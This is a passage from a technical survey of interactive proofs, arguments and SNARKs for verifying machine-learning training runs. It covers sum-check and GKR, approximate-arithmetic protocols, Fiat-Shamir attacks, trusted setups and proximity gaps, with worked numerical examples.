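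If the two sides exchange at most 20 bits, the tree has at most about two million partial conversations, but the verifier may have too many possible coin sequences to enumerate. Goldreich and Håstad therefore draw a random sample of the sequences and compute the value of the tree as if these were the only ones. With c bits of communication, there are at most 2^(c·2^c) prover strategies. For any one strategy, the chance that its success rate on the sample differs from its true rate by more than 0.1 shrinks exponentially with the size of the sample. A sample of size proportional to c · 2^c is therefore accurate to within 0.1 for all strategies at once, with probability 0.99.

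Kilian's argument uses polylogarithmic communication, at most a fixed power of log n bits, if subexponential-size circuits cannot find collisions in the hash function. The assumption has to be this strong because the hash values are so short that an attacker running in time polynomial in n already has subexponential time relative to their length. A strict proof with the same communication for an NP-complete language would put all of NP in randomised quasi-polynomial time, which is 2 to a power of log n. Few complexity theorists believe this is possible.

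More modest savings would also be surprising. A satisfiability formula with v variables has a witness of v bits. If a strict proof for satisfiability needed only v/log v bits of communication, a randomised algorithm could decide every such formula in time 2^O(v/log v) times a polynomial in the formula's length. This would refute the randomised form of the exponential time hypothesis, a common conjecture that satisfiability takes time exponential in v.

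### When only the prover's messages have to be short

We can't conclude anything about NP-complete languages from the last row of the table, because a machine with an NP oracle can decide them with a single query. Goldreich and Håstad could not simply drop the oracle, because some apparently hard problems, such as recognising non-squares, have proofs in which the prover sends only one bit.

*On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002), whose results first appeared in 2001, closed most of this gap. Its simplest theorem concerns proofs with perfect completeness, in which the honest prover always convinces the verifier when the instance is true. If the prover in such a proof sends at most b bits, every false instance has a written refutation that one can check in time 2^b · poly(n).

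To prove this, Goldreich and colleagues turn the protocol into a game against a dishonest verifier, which can choose its messages freely. The verifier wins if it can show, at the end, coin tosses that are consistent with its messages and lead to rejection. It can never do this against the honest prover on a true instance, because that prover succeeds for every sequence of coins. On a false instance, no prover strategy wins every time, so the verifier must have a winning strategy, since Zermelo's theorem guarantees that one side has one in a finite game of this kind.

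This winning strategy is the refutation. It lists the verifier's next message for every possible sequence of prover bits so far, which means at most 2,047 entries for b = 10. One can check the strategy by playing it against all 1,024 possible sequences of replies. If three-colouring had a perfectly complete proof in which the prover sent O(log n) bits, every graph without a three-colouring would have a polynomial-size refutation, and NP would equal coNP.

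When the honest prover sometimes fails, a single rejecting conversation refutes nothing. One has to show that at least ⅔ of the coin sequences lead to rejection, where a true instance would have at most ⅓. There are far too many to list, so Goldreich and colleagues construct an interactive proof that estimates their number by random sampling and follows every possible reply of the original prover. If the original proof had b prover bits and m messages, the new one has O(m) messages and complexity 2^b · poly(m^m, n), and it proves that an instance is false. Two limits on proofs for all of NP follow:

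- The prover cannot send only O(log n) bits in a constant number of messages, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.
- The prover cannot send only polylogarithmically many bits in any number of messages, unless every statement of the form "there is a w such that for every v" has an equivalent of the form "for every v there is a w" whose check runs in quasi-polynomial time.

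The collapse in the first case comes from the theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos that also limits statistical zero-knowledge proofs.

### How an argument escapes the limits

The game-tree method takes the best branch at each of the prover's moves, even if no feasible computation could find it. In Kilian's protocol, such branches can lead the verifier to accept a false instance. A hash function that maps 64 bytes to 32 has, on average, 2²⁵⁶ inputs per output. A prover with unlimited computing power could therefore start from any root and work down the tree, choosing a new pair of hashes at each level, to reach whatever value the verifier's question required. For example, it could open position 10 as 0 and position 11 as 13.2 without ever having had a table.

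For a typical hash function, the value of the game tree is therefore close to 1 whether the instance is true or false. Computing that value would not reveal which it is, so the short protocol does not give a fast algorithm for deciding the instance. The auditor is protected only because the false branches are hard to find.

### What the limits leave open

All of these limits depend on unproven conjectures. They describe how proof length must grow over an infinite family of instances, so they do not rule out a 128-kilobyte strict proof for one particular run.

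The theorems also concern the length of the witness rather than the length of the computation. Suppose a trainer encrypts its dataset under a 256-bit key and puts the 12.5-terabyte ciphertext in the instance, along with the starting weights, the random seed and the rule. The key then determines the data and the whole run, so it is a complete witness. Sending the key would be a 32-byte strict proof, although it would reveal the data and the auditor would have to repeat the training. The theorems therefore cannot rule out short strict proofs for such a relation. But the auditor would have to store the long ciphertext, whereas a Merkle root is only 32 bytes.

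The limits do not apply to a run in which everything is public. Anyone can decide a claim about such a run in polynomial time by repeating it, so a short proof would not make an intractable problem easy. Proofs for efficient computations, which researchers have developed since 2008, can therefore save the auditor most of the work of repeating the run without relying on a cryptographic assumption.

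## Efficient proofs without cryptographic assumptions, 2008 to 2026

Anyone with the data, starting weights, random seed and training rule can repeat a training run in time proportional to its length. The limits on short strict proofs therefore do not rule out a protocol that lets an auditor verify the run with a small fraction of its computation, however much computing power the trainer has.

Complexity theorists call such protocols doubly efficient interactive proofs. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier runs much faster than the computation itself. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* explains that these proofs can exist only for problems that a polynomial-time verifier could decide alone. They are still useful because the verifier is restricted to almost linear time, which is too short for it to decide the problem without the prover.

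### The sum-check protocol

Most of these proofs build on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed in the early 1990s. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over all 2ᴺ ways of setting its N variables to 0 or 1. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes the protocol as replacing this sum with a single evaluation at a random point.

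Take g(a, b) = 2ab + b + 3, with all arithmetic modulo 101. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 3, 4, 3 and 6, so the sum is 16. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up over b, leaves a open, and sends the result, g(a, 0) + g(a, 1) = 2a + 7.
2. The verifier sets a to 0 and 1 and checks that 7 + 9 = 16. It then picks a random value for a, say 40. The message gives 87 there, so the remaining claim is that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 87.
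3. The prover sends g(40, b) = 81b + 3.
4. The verifier checks that 3 + 84 = 87 and picks a random value for b, say 10. The message gives 813, which is 5 modulo 101.
5. The verifier computes g(40, 10) itself and checks that it is 5.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 20. It cannot send the true line, 2a + 7, because 7 + 9 is not 20, so it must send another, such as 6a + 7. Two different lines agree at no more than one value, here a = 0, and the verifier picks that value with probability 1/101. At a = 40 the false line gives 45 and the true one gives 87. The prover must now support the false value 45, perhaps with the line 39b + 3, which again agrees with the true line at only one value. At b = 10 this line gives 90, but the verifier computes g(40, 10) = 5, so it rejects the claim.

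The prover escapes detection only if the polynomials agree at one of the two random values, so the soundness error is at most 2/101. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) gives the general bound as the number of rounds times the degree, divided by the number of elements in the field. With 40 variables, degree 2 and a prime near 2¹²⁷, the error is below 10⁻³⁶, and the verifier reads 40 short messages instead of a trillion terms. The bound comes from counting the roots of polynomials, so it holds however much computing power the prover has.

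### Checking a circuit one layer at a time

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the full version of the GKR protocol, first published in 2008. GKR applies sum-check to a circuit whose gates are arranged in layers, with the output at the top and the input at the bottom. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below.

The polynomial g can encode the bottom layer, because its values when a and b are 0 or 1 are the four inputs 3, 4, 3 and 6. Let the layer above have two gates, one that adds the first two inputs to get 7 and one that multiplies the last two to get 18. The encoding of this layer is V(z) = 7 + 11z, which is 7 at z = 0 and 18 at z = 1.

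Suppose the prover claims that V(50) = 52 modulo 101. The verifier does not know the values 7 and 18, but it knows how the gates are wired. It can therefore rewrite V(50) as a sum over every gate and every possible pair of inputs to it. A wiring polynomial makes a term zero unless the gate has those two inputs. Here the sum has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 terms, of which 30 are zero. A five-round sum-check reduces the claim about this sum to the values of g at two random points. The prover supplies these two values, and one more short exchange reduces them to a single claim about g at a random point on the line through those two points. The prover and verifier repeat this process for each layer until the only remaining claim is about the encoding of the input. The verifier knows the input, so it checks that claim itself.

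GKR needs no hash function because the prover does not have to commit to a record of the computation, as it does in Kilian's protocol. Instead, the prover must support each claim about one layer with a claim about the layer below. If a claim about one layer is false, the claims about all the layers below it are also false, except with small probability.

The main theorem covers circuits of size S and depth d, on inputs of n bits, that a machine with memory O(log S) can generate. The prover runs in time polynomial in S. The verifier runs in time n · poly(d, log S) with memory O(log S), and they exchange d · polylog(S) bits. The verifier always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most ½. Repeating the protocol reduces this probability. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the verifier's time more precisely, as the depth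 times a polylogarithmic factor plus roughly the length of the input.

The protocol restricts how the circuit is generated because the verifier has to evaluate the wiring polynomials without reading the whole circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover compute these values and prove them correct with a second, simpler protocol for computations that need little memory. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can compute the values before it sees the input, in time polynomial in S, but it can use them only once, because a prover that has seen the random points could cheat if they were reused.

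### The depth of a training run

GKR suits wide, shallow computations, whereas training is both wide and deep because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

By a rough estimate, the circuit for a training run of a million steps on a network with a hundred layers has a depth of about 3 × 10⁹, before counting normalisation and other functions. Each step goes through the layers once to compute the predictions and once in reverse to compute the derivatives, so 2 × 10⁸ layer computations have to happen in order. The estimate assumes that each value in a layer is a sum of 16,000 products, which takes one level of gates for the multiplications and 14 levels to add the products in pairs.

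If the training run has 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as Llama 3.1's did, an average level has about 10¹⁶ gates, and numbering them takes 54 bits. The sum-check for one level then has 3 × 54 = 162 rounds, and the whole proof has about half a trillion rounds. Each message contains three 16-byte coefficients, so the trainer sends about 23 terabytes. The auditor does a few dozen multiplications per round, on the order of 10¹³ in total, and must also evaluate the wiring and read the input. An ordinary computer could do those multiplications in about a day, whereas repeating the training would take a trillion times as many operations.

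So the auditor could do the arithmetic, even at this depth. The delay is harder to accept, because the trainer must send each message before seeing the random value that tests it. If each round trip takes a millisecond, half a trillion of them take about 15 years. If the two machines are in the same building and a round trip takes ten microseconds, the proof takes about eight weeks. The trainer could replace the auditor's random values with hashes of its own messages and send everything at once, but the result would be an argument rather than a proof, and cryptographers have found attacks on some protocols of this kind.

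Splitting the run would also help. If the auditor had the weights at the start and end of every step, it could check all the steps in parallel. Each check would need only about half a million rounds, which would take about eight minutes at one millisecond per round. But the snapshots would total 810 petabytes, and replacing them with hashes would again turn the proof into an argument.

### Long computations with little memory

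In *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) removed the dependence on depth for computations that use little memory. If a machine can decide a problem in time polynomial in n with memory S, then for every constant δ between 0 and 1, the problem has an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds and poly(S) · n^δ bits of communication. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, its prover runs in polynomial time, and its verifier runs in time roughly n + poly(S) · n^δ.

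The protocol cuts a long computation into k shorter ones, and the prover sends the states of the machine at the cuts. Reingold and colleagues developed a way to check the k resulting claims together with much less than k times the work of checking one. Checking every piece separately would save no work, and checking a few at random could miss an error that a cheating prover had confined to one piece.

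They first explain the idea for claims that each have exactly one correct proof, written as a PCP. The prover arranges the k proofs as the rows of a table and sends the parity of every column, a string no longer than a single proof. After receiving the parities, the verifier names a few columns, and the prover sends them in full. The verifier runs the PCP checker on each row and checks the columns against the parities. With 1,000 proofs of a million bits each and 100 columns, the prover sends 1.1 million bits instead of a billion.

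If the prover departs from the correct table in only one row, the other rows and the parities determine that row, so the prover has fixed it before hearing the questions, as the PCP guarantee requires. A prover that departs from the table in many rows can get around the parities, but a random sample of rows is likely to include a bad one. The full protocol has to extend this from written proofs to interactive ones, in which the prover must have only one successful strategy.

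Training does not fit the theorem well, because it uses a great deal of memory. The weights of the Llama 3.1 model alone take 810 gigabytes, or 6.5 × 10¹² bits. The theorem does not specify the power of S, but if the auditor's work grew with the square of the memory, it would take about 4 × 10²⁵ steps, as many as the training itself. Chen and colleagues have since improved the dependence on the computation's running time T, with a protocol whose verifier runs in time polynomial in S and in 2^√(log T). For T = 3.8 × 10²⁵, 2^√(log T) is only about 600, so the bound is too large because of the memory.

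Better protocols cannot fully remove the dependence on memory. Reingold and colleagues point out that if the communication and the verifier's memory both stay below some bound B, then a machine without a prover can decide the problem using memory polynomial in B, by evaluating the game tree that Goldreich and Håstad used for their limits. If some training procedure cannot be done without a lot of memory, it therefore has no strict proof that is both short and checkable with little memory, even when all the data are public. Nobody has shown that training needs that much memory, and the loss of polynomial factors makes the limit hard to apply to one run of fixed size. But Kilian's argument works for every polynomial-time computation, however much memory it uses, so arguments have an advantage over strict proofs here even when nothing needs to be kept secret.

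### The auditor has to know the input

At the end of the sum-check example, the verifier computed g(40, 10) itself. If g encodes the inputs 3, 4, 3 and 6, this value is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights at (40, 10) are 48, 14, 44 and 97. The sum is 914, which is 5 modulo 101. None of the weights is zero, so changing any one input would change the result, and the verifier therefore has to read all of them.

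Without this last step the protocol proves nothing about these inputs. The false messages 6a + 7 and 39b + 3 are exactly what an honest trainer would send if the inputs were 3, 4, 3 and 10, which do add up to 20, so every earlier check succeeds. The auditor catches the lie only because the encoding of the real inputs has the value 5 at (40, 10), where the trainer's messages require 90. If the auditor has never seen the inputs, the trainer can claim that the value is 90, and the auditor cannot tell that the claim is false.

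The case for strict proofs is therefore strongest when the auditor may see the data. The auditor could be a customer who supplies a dataset and pays a contractor to train on it, or an inspector who has access to the trainer's files but no supercomputer. Either would have to read the dataset once, 12.5 terabytes in the earlier example, and could then check the run without trusting the trainer or any conjecture about hash functions.

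When the data are private, the trainer has to commit to them, and it can do so in two ways.

The first is a statistically binding commitment to the whole dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues use this approach to turn their protocol, GKR, into a zero-knowledge proof. The prover commits to its witness and then runs GKR, sending commitments to its messages instead of the messages themselves. The verifier sends its random values openly, since they don't depend on anything it reads. At the end, the prover uses an older zero-knowledge protocol to show that the hidden messages would have made the GKR verifier accept. This last claim is small because the verifier's computation is far smaller than the circuit.

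The theorem assumes one-way functions exist and applies to any NP relation that a polynomial-size circuit of depth d can check, with a witness of k bits and a security parameter κ of at least log n. The proof is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, and the communication is k · poly(κ, d). Earlier protocols kept communication close to the witness length only for relations that constant-depth circuits can check, which excludes many cryptographic operations. Reingold and colleagues obtained a similar result, with a constant number of rounds, for relations that can be checked using little memory.

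In a proof of training, the witness includes the dataset, so the auditor receives commitments at least as long as the dataset. Putting an encrypted dataset in the instance and committing only to the key shortens the witness, but the auditor still has to receive and read a ciphertext as long as the data.

The second way is to put a Merkle root in the instance and have the trainer prove that its claimed value of the encoding matches the data under that root. Sum-check remains sound against any prover, but the root binds the trainer to the original data only if the trainer cannot find hash collisions. A trainer that uses a short commitment to arbitrary private data therefore produces an argument, even if every other step is a proof in the strict sense.

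### Proofs about approximate arithmetic

GKR and sum-check, as described so far, work with exact arithmetic in a finite field, while training uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. One solution is to fix the rounding rules and check the run bit for bit. Two papers from 2026 explore another solution, in which the prover shows only that a result is close to the correct one.

*Sum-Check Protocol for Approximate Computations* (Bitan, Destefano and colleagues, 2026) adapts sum-check to real and complex numbers but leaves circuits as an open problem. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a version of GKR in which the prover and verifier both compute with rounded complex numbers.

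Rounding weakens the usual argument for soundness. In a finite field, the verifier relies on a false message rarely agreeing with the true one at a random point. A verifier that rounds must also accept small differences, and two polynomials can be close at many points without being equal at any of them. In the simplest form of the new protocol, the sums run over 1 and −1, and the verifier draws each random value r from the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. If the claimed sum is wrong by 4, the prover can send a false message that differs from the true one by 2 + 2r, which adds up to 4 over r = 1 and r = −1. The error almost disappears when r is close to −1, and the chance that it shrinks to 0.04 or less is about 0.6%. Smaller reductions are much more likely, and they multiply over many rounds.

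Das and colleagues bound how much the error can shrink in a round, except with small probability. They then work backwards from the input layer to find how small the tolerance must be for a large output error to survive to the end. They also change the step that merges two claims into one. Their bounds hold on the unit circle, but a random point on the line through two points may lie off it, so the verifier instead multiplies the second claimed value by a random complex number of modulus 1 and adds the result to the first.

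Their theorem covers a layered circuit C of additions and multiplications over the complex numbers, with publicly known bounds on the size of its values and on the coefficients of the wiring polynomials. For every tolerance Δ and soundness error ε, there is a smaller tolerance Δ₀ with two properties:

- If the claimed output is within Δ₀ of the exact output C(x), the verifier always accepts the honest prover.
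- If it is further than Δ from C(x), the verifier accepts any prover, however powerful, with probability at most ε.

The theorem does not cover outputs between the two tolerances, and for a deep circuit the gap between them is very large. For a circuit of size S and depth L, the number of extra bits of precision that suffices grows roughly as L · log S · log(L · log S / ε). With the earlier depth of 3 × 10⁹, S = 3.8 × 10²⁵ and ε = 1/100, this is about 10¹³ bits, ignoring the constant factor, so a single number would take more than a terabyte. For one training step, the formula still gives several million bits. These are upper bounds, and a better analysis may lower them.

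The honest trainer also has to start from values of nearly this precision. The theorem compares the trainer's claim with the exact result of the circuit, and a run in 16-bit arithmetic drifts from that result as rounding errors add up. The trainer would therefore have to redo the computation at very high precision instead of proving the run it had carried out. Producing the messages would take on the order of S log S further operations, where log S is 85 at this size.

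The paper includes a zero-knowledge version, which assumes one-way functions and is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It distinguishes the case where some witness brings the circuit's output within Δ₀ of the claimed output from the case where every witness leaves the two more than Δ apart. Communication is nearly linear in the witness length, times a polynomial in the circuit's depth, the precision and the security parameter. This bound holds if a Boolean circuit of nearly the same length as the witness can check and encode it, and if the number of circuit inputs that depend on the witness is at most proportional to the witness length.

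Its final step uses "MPC in the head". The prover splits the hidden messages among five imaginary parties, simulates them jointly running the verifier's checks, and commits to a record of what each party sees. The verifier opens two of the five records and looks for inconsistencies. A false claim passes one such test with probability at most 15/16, and the protocol runs 35 of them. Adding the probability of passing all 35 to the error of ⅛ in the approximate GKR part gives a total error of about 0.23, and repeating the entire protocol 19 times brings this below 2⁻⁴⁰.

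The commitments are also large. The scheme that Das and colleagues use turns each bit into a string of 3κ bits, which is 384 bits for κ = 128, so a 12.5-terabyte dataset requires 4.8 petabytes of commitments. If the trainer makes new commitments in each of the 19 repetitions, it sends about 91 petabytes for the data alone.

The paper's one-round arguments need far less communication. They rely on private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a database entry without revealing which one. The prover tabulates its answers to every possible challenge, and the verifier retrieves the answers it needs in a single exchange. This removes the interaction without hashing, as Goldwasser and colleagues had already done for exact arithmetic. However, soundness now holds only against provers of bounded size and depends on a strong assumption about the retrieval scheme. The communication is polynomial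 in the security parameter, the depth, the precision and log S. It is polylogarithmic in the input length only if the first three are also polylogarithmic in that length and S is polynomial in it. A training run with a depth in the billions would be far from meeting these conditions.

These arguments do not suit a confidential audit either. The verifier has to know the input, only the verifier that asked the questions can check the answer, and Das and colleagues do not claim zero knowledge for them. Their paper gives theorems but no implementation, and nobody has published a training-run proof made with either approximate protocol.

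## Non-interactive arguments and the assumptions behind them, 1986 to 2026

In an interactive protocol, the auditor must be present throughout to send random values that the trainer cannot predict. If the protocol is zero-knowledge, the auditor cannot use the record to convince anyone else, so the trainer would have to repeat the protocol for every regulator, customer and court. For a deep circuit, the round trips alone could take years. A single file that anyone can check at any time avoids these problems. Micali's CS proofs have this form. They use a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986 to turn identification protocols into digital signatures.

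### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash

The Fiat-Shamir transformation applies to public-coin protocols, in which the verifier sends nothing but random values. The prover computes these values itself:

1. It works out its first message as in the interactive protocol.
2. It hashes the statement together with this message and uses the result as the verifier's challenge.
3. It answers the challenge. If there are more rounds, it gets each new challenge by hashing the statement and all messages so far.
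4. It puts its messages into a file. The verifier recomputes the hashes and runs the original checks.

In the earlier example of Schnorr's protocol, the secret is 7, the public value is 13 and the first message is 8. If hashing 13 and 8 gives the challenge 2, the answer is 6, and the file contains 8 and 6. The auditor also hashes 13 and 8 to get 2, then makes the same check as a live verifier.

The hash has to cover the statement as well as the messages. Otherwise a prover could pick a first message and an answer, hash the message to get the challenge, and then solve the checking equation for the public value. The prover would then have a valid proof for a value whose discrete logarithm it does not know.

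If the hash function is a random oracle, the file can still be zero-knowledge. The simulator may choose the oracle's answers, so it picks the challenge first, builds a message to match, and then sets that message's hash to the challenge. The earlier result that a single message cannot be zero-knowledge for hard problems does not apply, because it covers only parties who share nothing but the instance.

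### Retrying in private

A trainer preparing a proof file can discard failed attempts and submit only a success, whereas the auditor sees any failure in a live check. In the toy Schnorr protocol, a prover without the secret can guess a challenge, build a first message that works for that guess, and hash it. The hash matches the guess one time in eleven, so the prover needs about eleven attempts.

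A soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is small enough in a live exchange. In a non-interactive argument, a cheater can search offline for a message whose hash gives a challenge they can answer. This takes about 2⁴⁰ hash evaluations, or about 18 minutes at a billion evaluations per second. Designers of non-interactive arguments therefore aim to make cheating require about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, which they call 128 bits of security.

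Protocols that repeat a weak test many times in sequence lose far more security. The squares protocol reaches an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ after 40 rounds, with one coin toss in each. If the trainer derives the coins by hashing round by round, it can retry each round until the coin matches its guess. This takes two attempts per round on average, so it can pass all 40 rounds with about 80 hash evaluations. To raise that number back to 2⁴⁰, the protocol has to make the trainer fix all 40 first messages together and take the 40 coins from a single hash.

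Designers can also make each attempt take more computation through grinding. Before using a challenge, the prover has to find a number that, hashed with its messages so far, gives an output starting with, say, 20 zero bits. An honest prover does this once, with about a million hash evaluations, but a cheater has to repeat it for every attempt, so grinding adds about 20 bits of security.

### The parts of a modern SNARK

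A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short file of this kind from which an extractor could in principle recover the witness. Most designs have three parts.

A compiler first turns the relation into constraints, which are equations over a finite field. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, describe the two formats that dominate in practice. In R1CS, each constraint states that the product of two linear expressions equals a third. One step of the toy training run takes two such constraints:

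θ · a = u

(u − b) · a = 10 · (θ − θ_new)

In the second step, θ is 0.2, a is 2, b is 3 and θ_new is 0.72, so u is 0.4 and both sides of the second constraint equal −5.2. The other format, PLONKish, arranges the values in a table and can also require that certain values appear in a public list of allowed combinations. These lookups are an efficient way to handle functions like ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is awkward to write as a polynomial equation.

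The trainer then encodes its values as polynomials and commits to them. It opens the commitments at a random point, which the Fiat-Shamir transformation supplies. The auditor can then check all the constraints at once by testing an equation at that point, as in the earlier example with W and Q.

| Part | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|
| Constraints | They express the intended relation, with nothing missing |
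| Commitment | The trainer cannot open it in two ways |
| Fiat-Shamir transformation | The hash function gives a cheater no more help than a random oracle would |

### Commitments from pairings and from hashes

Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published the best-known pairing-based commitment in 2010. It uses a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. A setup procedure picks a secret number τ, publishes g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and further powers, and then destroys τ. Anyone can combine the published elements into g^(f(τ)) for a polynomial f of their choice, and this single group element is the commitment to f.

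Suppose the trainer has committed to W(x) = 0.04x + 0.16x², whose value at 2 is the final weight of the toy run, 0.72. Since W(x) − 0.72 is zero at x = 2, it is a multiple of x − 2:

W(x) − 0.72 = (x − 2)(0.16x + 0.36).

The trainer opens W at 2 by sending a commitment to the quotient, 0.16x + 0.36. The auditor checks that the equation holds at x = τ using a pairing, an operation on two group elements that multiplies their hidden exponents. For a false value such as 0.90, the division leaves a remainder, so there is no quotient polynomial to commit to.

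Someone who knows τ can forge a proof without a polynomial. If τ is 10, then W(τ) is 16.4 and the honest quotient at τ is 1.96. To claim the value 0.90, the cheater computes (16.4 − 0.90)/(10 − 2) = 1.9375, with the arithmetic done modulo the size of the group, and sends g raised to that power, which passes the auditor's check.

Pairing-based systems of this kind therefore need a trusted setup. Several parties usually run it together, each contributing a secret share of τ, and a forger would need every share. An auditor that took part and destroyed its own share does not have to trust the others. Groth16, a widely used system from 2016, needs a new setup for each circuit, but its proofs are only three group elements, which take up less than 200 bytes in common groups.

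A large quantum computer could compute τ from g and g^τ, however carefully the parties had run the setup, and its owner could then forge proofs at will. The private data would remain safe, at least in systems with perfect zero knowledge, such as Groth16.

Hash-based systems commit with Merkle roots, as Kilian's argument does, and their setup creates no secret that could leak. Quantum computers also threaten them less. The best known general attack, Grover's search algorithm, would reduce 2¹²⁸ attempts to about 2⁶⁴, but these would be slow quantum steps that are hard to run in parallel. However, hash-based proofs are long, often hundreds of kilobytes. Some designers wrap such a proof in a short pairing-based one, which brings back the trusted setup. The Ethereum Foundation's (2025) criteria for systems that prove blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain in real time limit proofs to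 300 kibibytes and rule out wrappers with trusted setups.

### Attacks on the Fiat-Shamir transformation

A real hash function is a short public program, unlike a random oracle, which has no description shorter than a table of all its answers. According to Chen, Lombardi and colleagues in *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?*, designers usually prove a protocol sound with a random oracle and then trust that a sufficiently unstructured hash function, such as SHA-2, will work in its place.

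In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai showed that this trust can be misplaced. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* constructs three-message identification schemes that are secure with a live verifier but that the transformation turns into insecure signature schemes, whichever hash function it uses. The construction builds on a technique of Boaz Barak. Suppose a protocol also accepts any prover who commits to a program and then shows that the program predicts the verifier's challenge. A cheater can't exploit this with a live verifier, because the prover has to commit before the random challenge arrives. After the transformation, the hash function computes the challenge, so a cheater can commit to the code of the hash function.

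Nobody would put such an alternative into a protocol by accident, and for two decades all the known failures were contrived in this way. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a protocol designed for ordinary use, in which the prover commits to a private input and then runs GKR. For every hash function, they can construct a circuit and an accepting file for a false claim about its output. Roughly, the circuit evaluates the hash function itself, which lets a cheater prepare for challenges that should have been unpredictable. They can also rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but allows a forged file for any output the attacker wants.

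In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier calls the attack's circumstances still highly contrived and does not expect it to lead to practical breaks. His view is reasonable when independent engineers have written the circuit. But a trainer normally designs the model and training code that the circuit has to represent, and so has the kind of influence the attack requires.

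The auditor can insist that the trainer fix the circuit before anyone draws the hash function at random from a family. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also describe versions of their attack in which the circuit does not depend on the hash function, but these need either a very deep circuit or further assumptions. Another defence is to use a hash function too deep for the circuit to evaluate. This is difficult for training, because SHA-256 takes a few thousand levels of gates, while the circuit for a million training steps has about three billion levels. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, look for a modified transformation that would be secure with a concrete hash function.

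The Fiat-Shamir transformation has somewhat better theoretical support when the interactive protocol is a proof in the strict sense. Cryptographers have constructed a hash function that keeps the transformation sound for such proofs, assuming very strong forms of program obfuscation, but it is far from practical. This result does not apply to a SNARK that starts from a short commitment, because its interactive protocol is already an argument.

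### The Gentry-Wichs barrier

In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs gave strong evidence that the usual kind of security proof cannot show that a SNARK for all of NP is secure under a standard assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring. Such a proof would have been one way to avoid random oracles.

The usual security proof is a reduction, an efficient program that can use any successful forger to break the assumption, without looking inside the forger. Gentry and Wichs describe a forger with unlimited computing power that picks a false statement and finds an accepting file for it. If some NP problems are hard enough, no efficient program can tell certain false statements from true ones. Because the files are so short, the forger can choose its file so that the pair looks, to any efficient program, like a true statement with an honest file.

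We can replace this forger with an ordinary program that picks true statements along with their witnesses and makes honest files. The reduction cannot distinguish the two, so it still breaks the assumption. The reduction and the ordinary program are both efficient, so together they are an efficient attack on the assumption. The reduction therefore cannot exist unless the assumption is false.

The result covers only provers who choose the statement after seeing the public parameters, and only assumptions that an efficient referee can test, as one can test a claimed factorisation by multiplying. The security of a particular SNARK is not such an assumption, because the referee would have to recognise that a statement is false. The "knowledge assumptions" behind many pairing-based systems do not qualify either. They state that anyone who produces group elements of a certain form must know the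 exponents behind them, so disproving one would require showing that no extractor can find the exponents.

None of this is an attack on a SNARK, but an auditor who needs a short file about private data will normally have to accept either an idealised model or one of these untestable assumptions.

If the data are public, the auditor can use an argument that rests on a standard assumption instead of a random oracle. In 2021 Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin constructed short non-interactive arguments for every deterministic polynomial-time computation. Their security relies on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. This problem is closely linked to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm for it. The length of the argument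 grows only polylogarithmically with the number of steps in the computation. A customer who supplied the dataset and knew the starting weights and random seed could therefore, in principle, receive a short file proving that the whole run was carried out correctly. The theorem does not show how to produce such a file with a practical amount of computation.

### Proximity gaps

Hash-based SNARKs also depend on a question in coding theory, which arises when the auditor tests whether the trainer's tables contain the values of low-degree polynomials. The tables that fully meet this condition form a Reed-Solomon code, which consists of the values at n points of all polynomials of degree below k and has rate ρ = k/n. Any two of these polynomials agree at fewer than k points, so their tables differ in more than a fraction 1 − ρ of their entries.

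Testing every table separately would take a lot of computation. With two tables f and g, the auditor instead picks a random number z and tests the combination f + z · g. This is safe only if tables that would fail the test separately rarely have a combination that passes. A code has a proximity gap up to distance δ if, whenever f + z · g is within δ of the code for more than a limited number of values of z, two tables in the code agree with f and g respectively on the same set of places, and that set makes up at least about a 1 − δ fraction of all places.

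The choice of δ determines how many entries the auditor has to read. If a table is further than δ from the code, s random entries fail to reveal this with probability at most about (1 − δ)ˢ. For rate ½ and a target of 2⁻¹²⁸, the numbers are as follows:

| δ | Evidence for a proximity gap just below δ | Entries to read |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, half the code's minimum distance | theorem | 309 |
| 0.293, the Johnson radius 1 − √ρ | theorem | 256 |
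| 0.5, the capacity 1 − ρ | conjecture, refuted in strong forms in 2025 | 128 |

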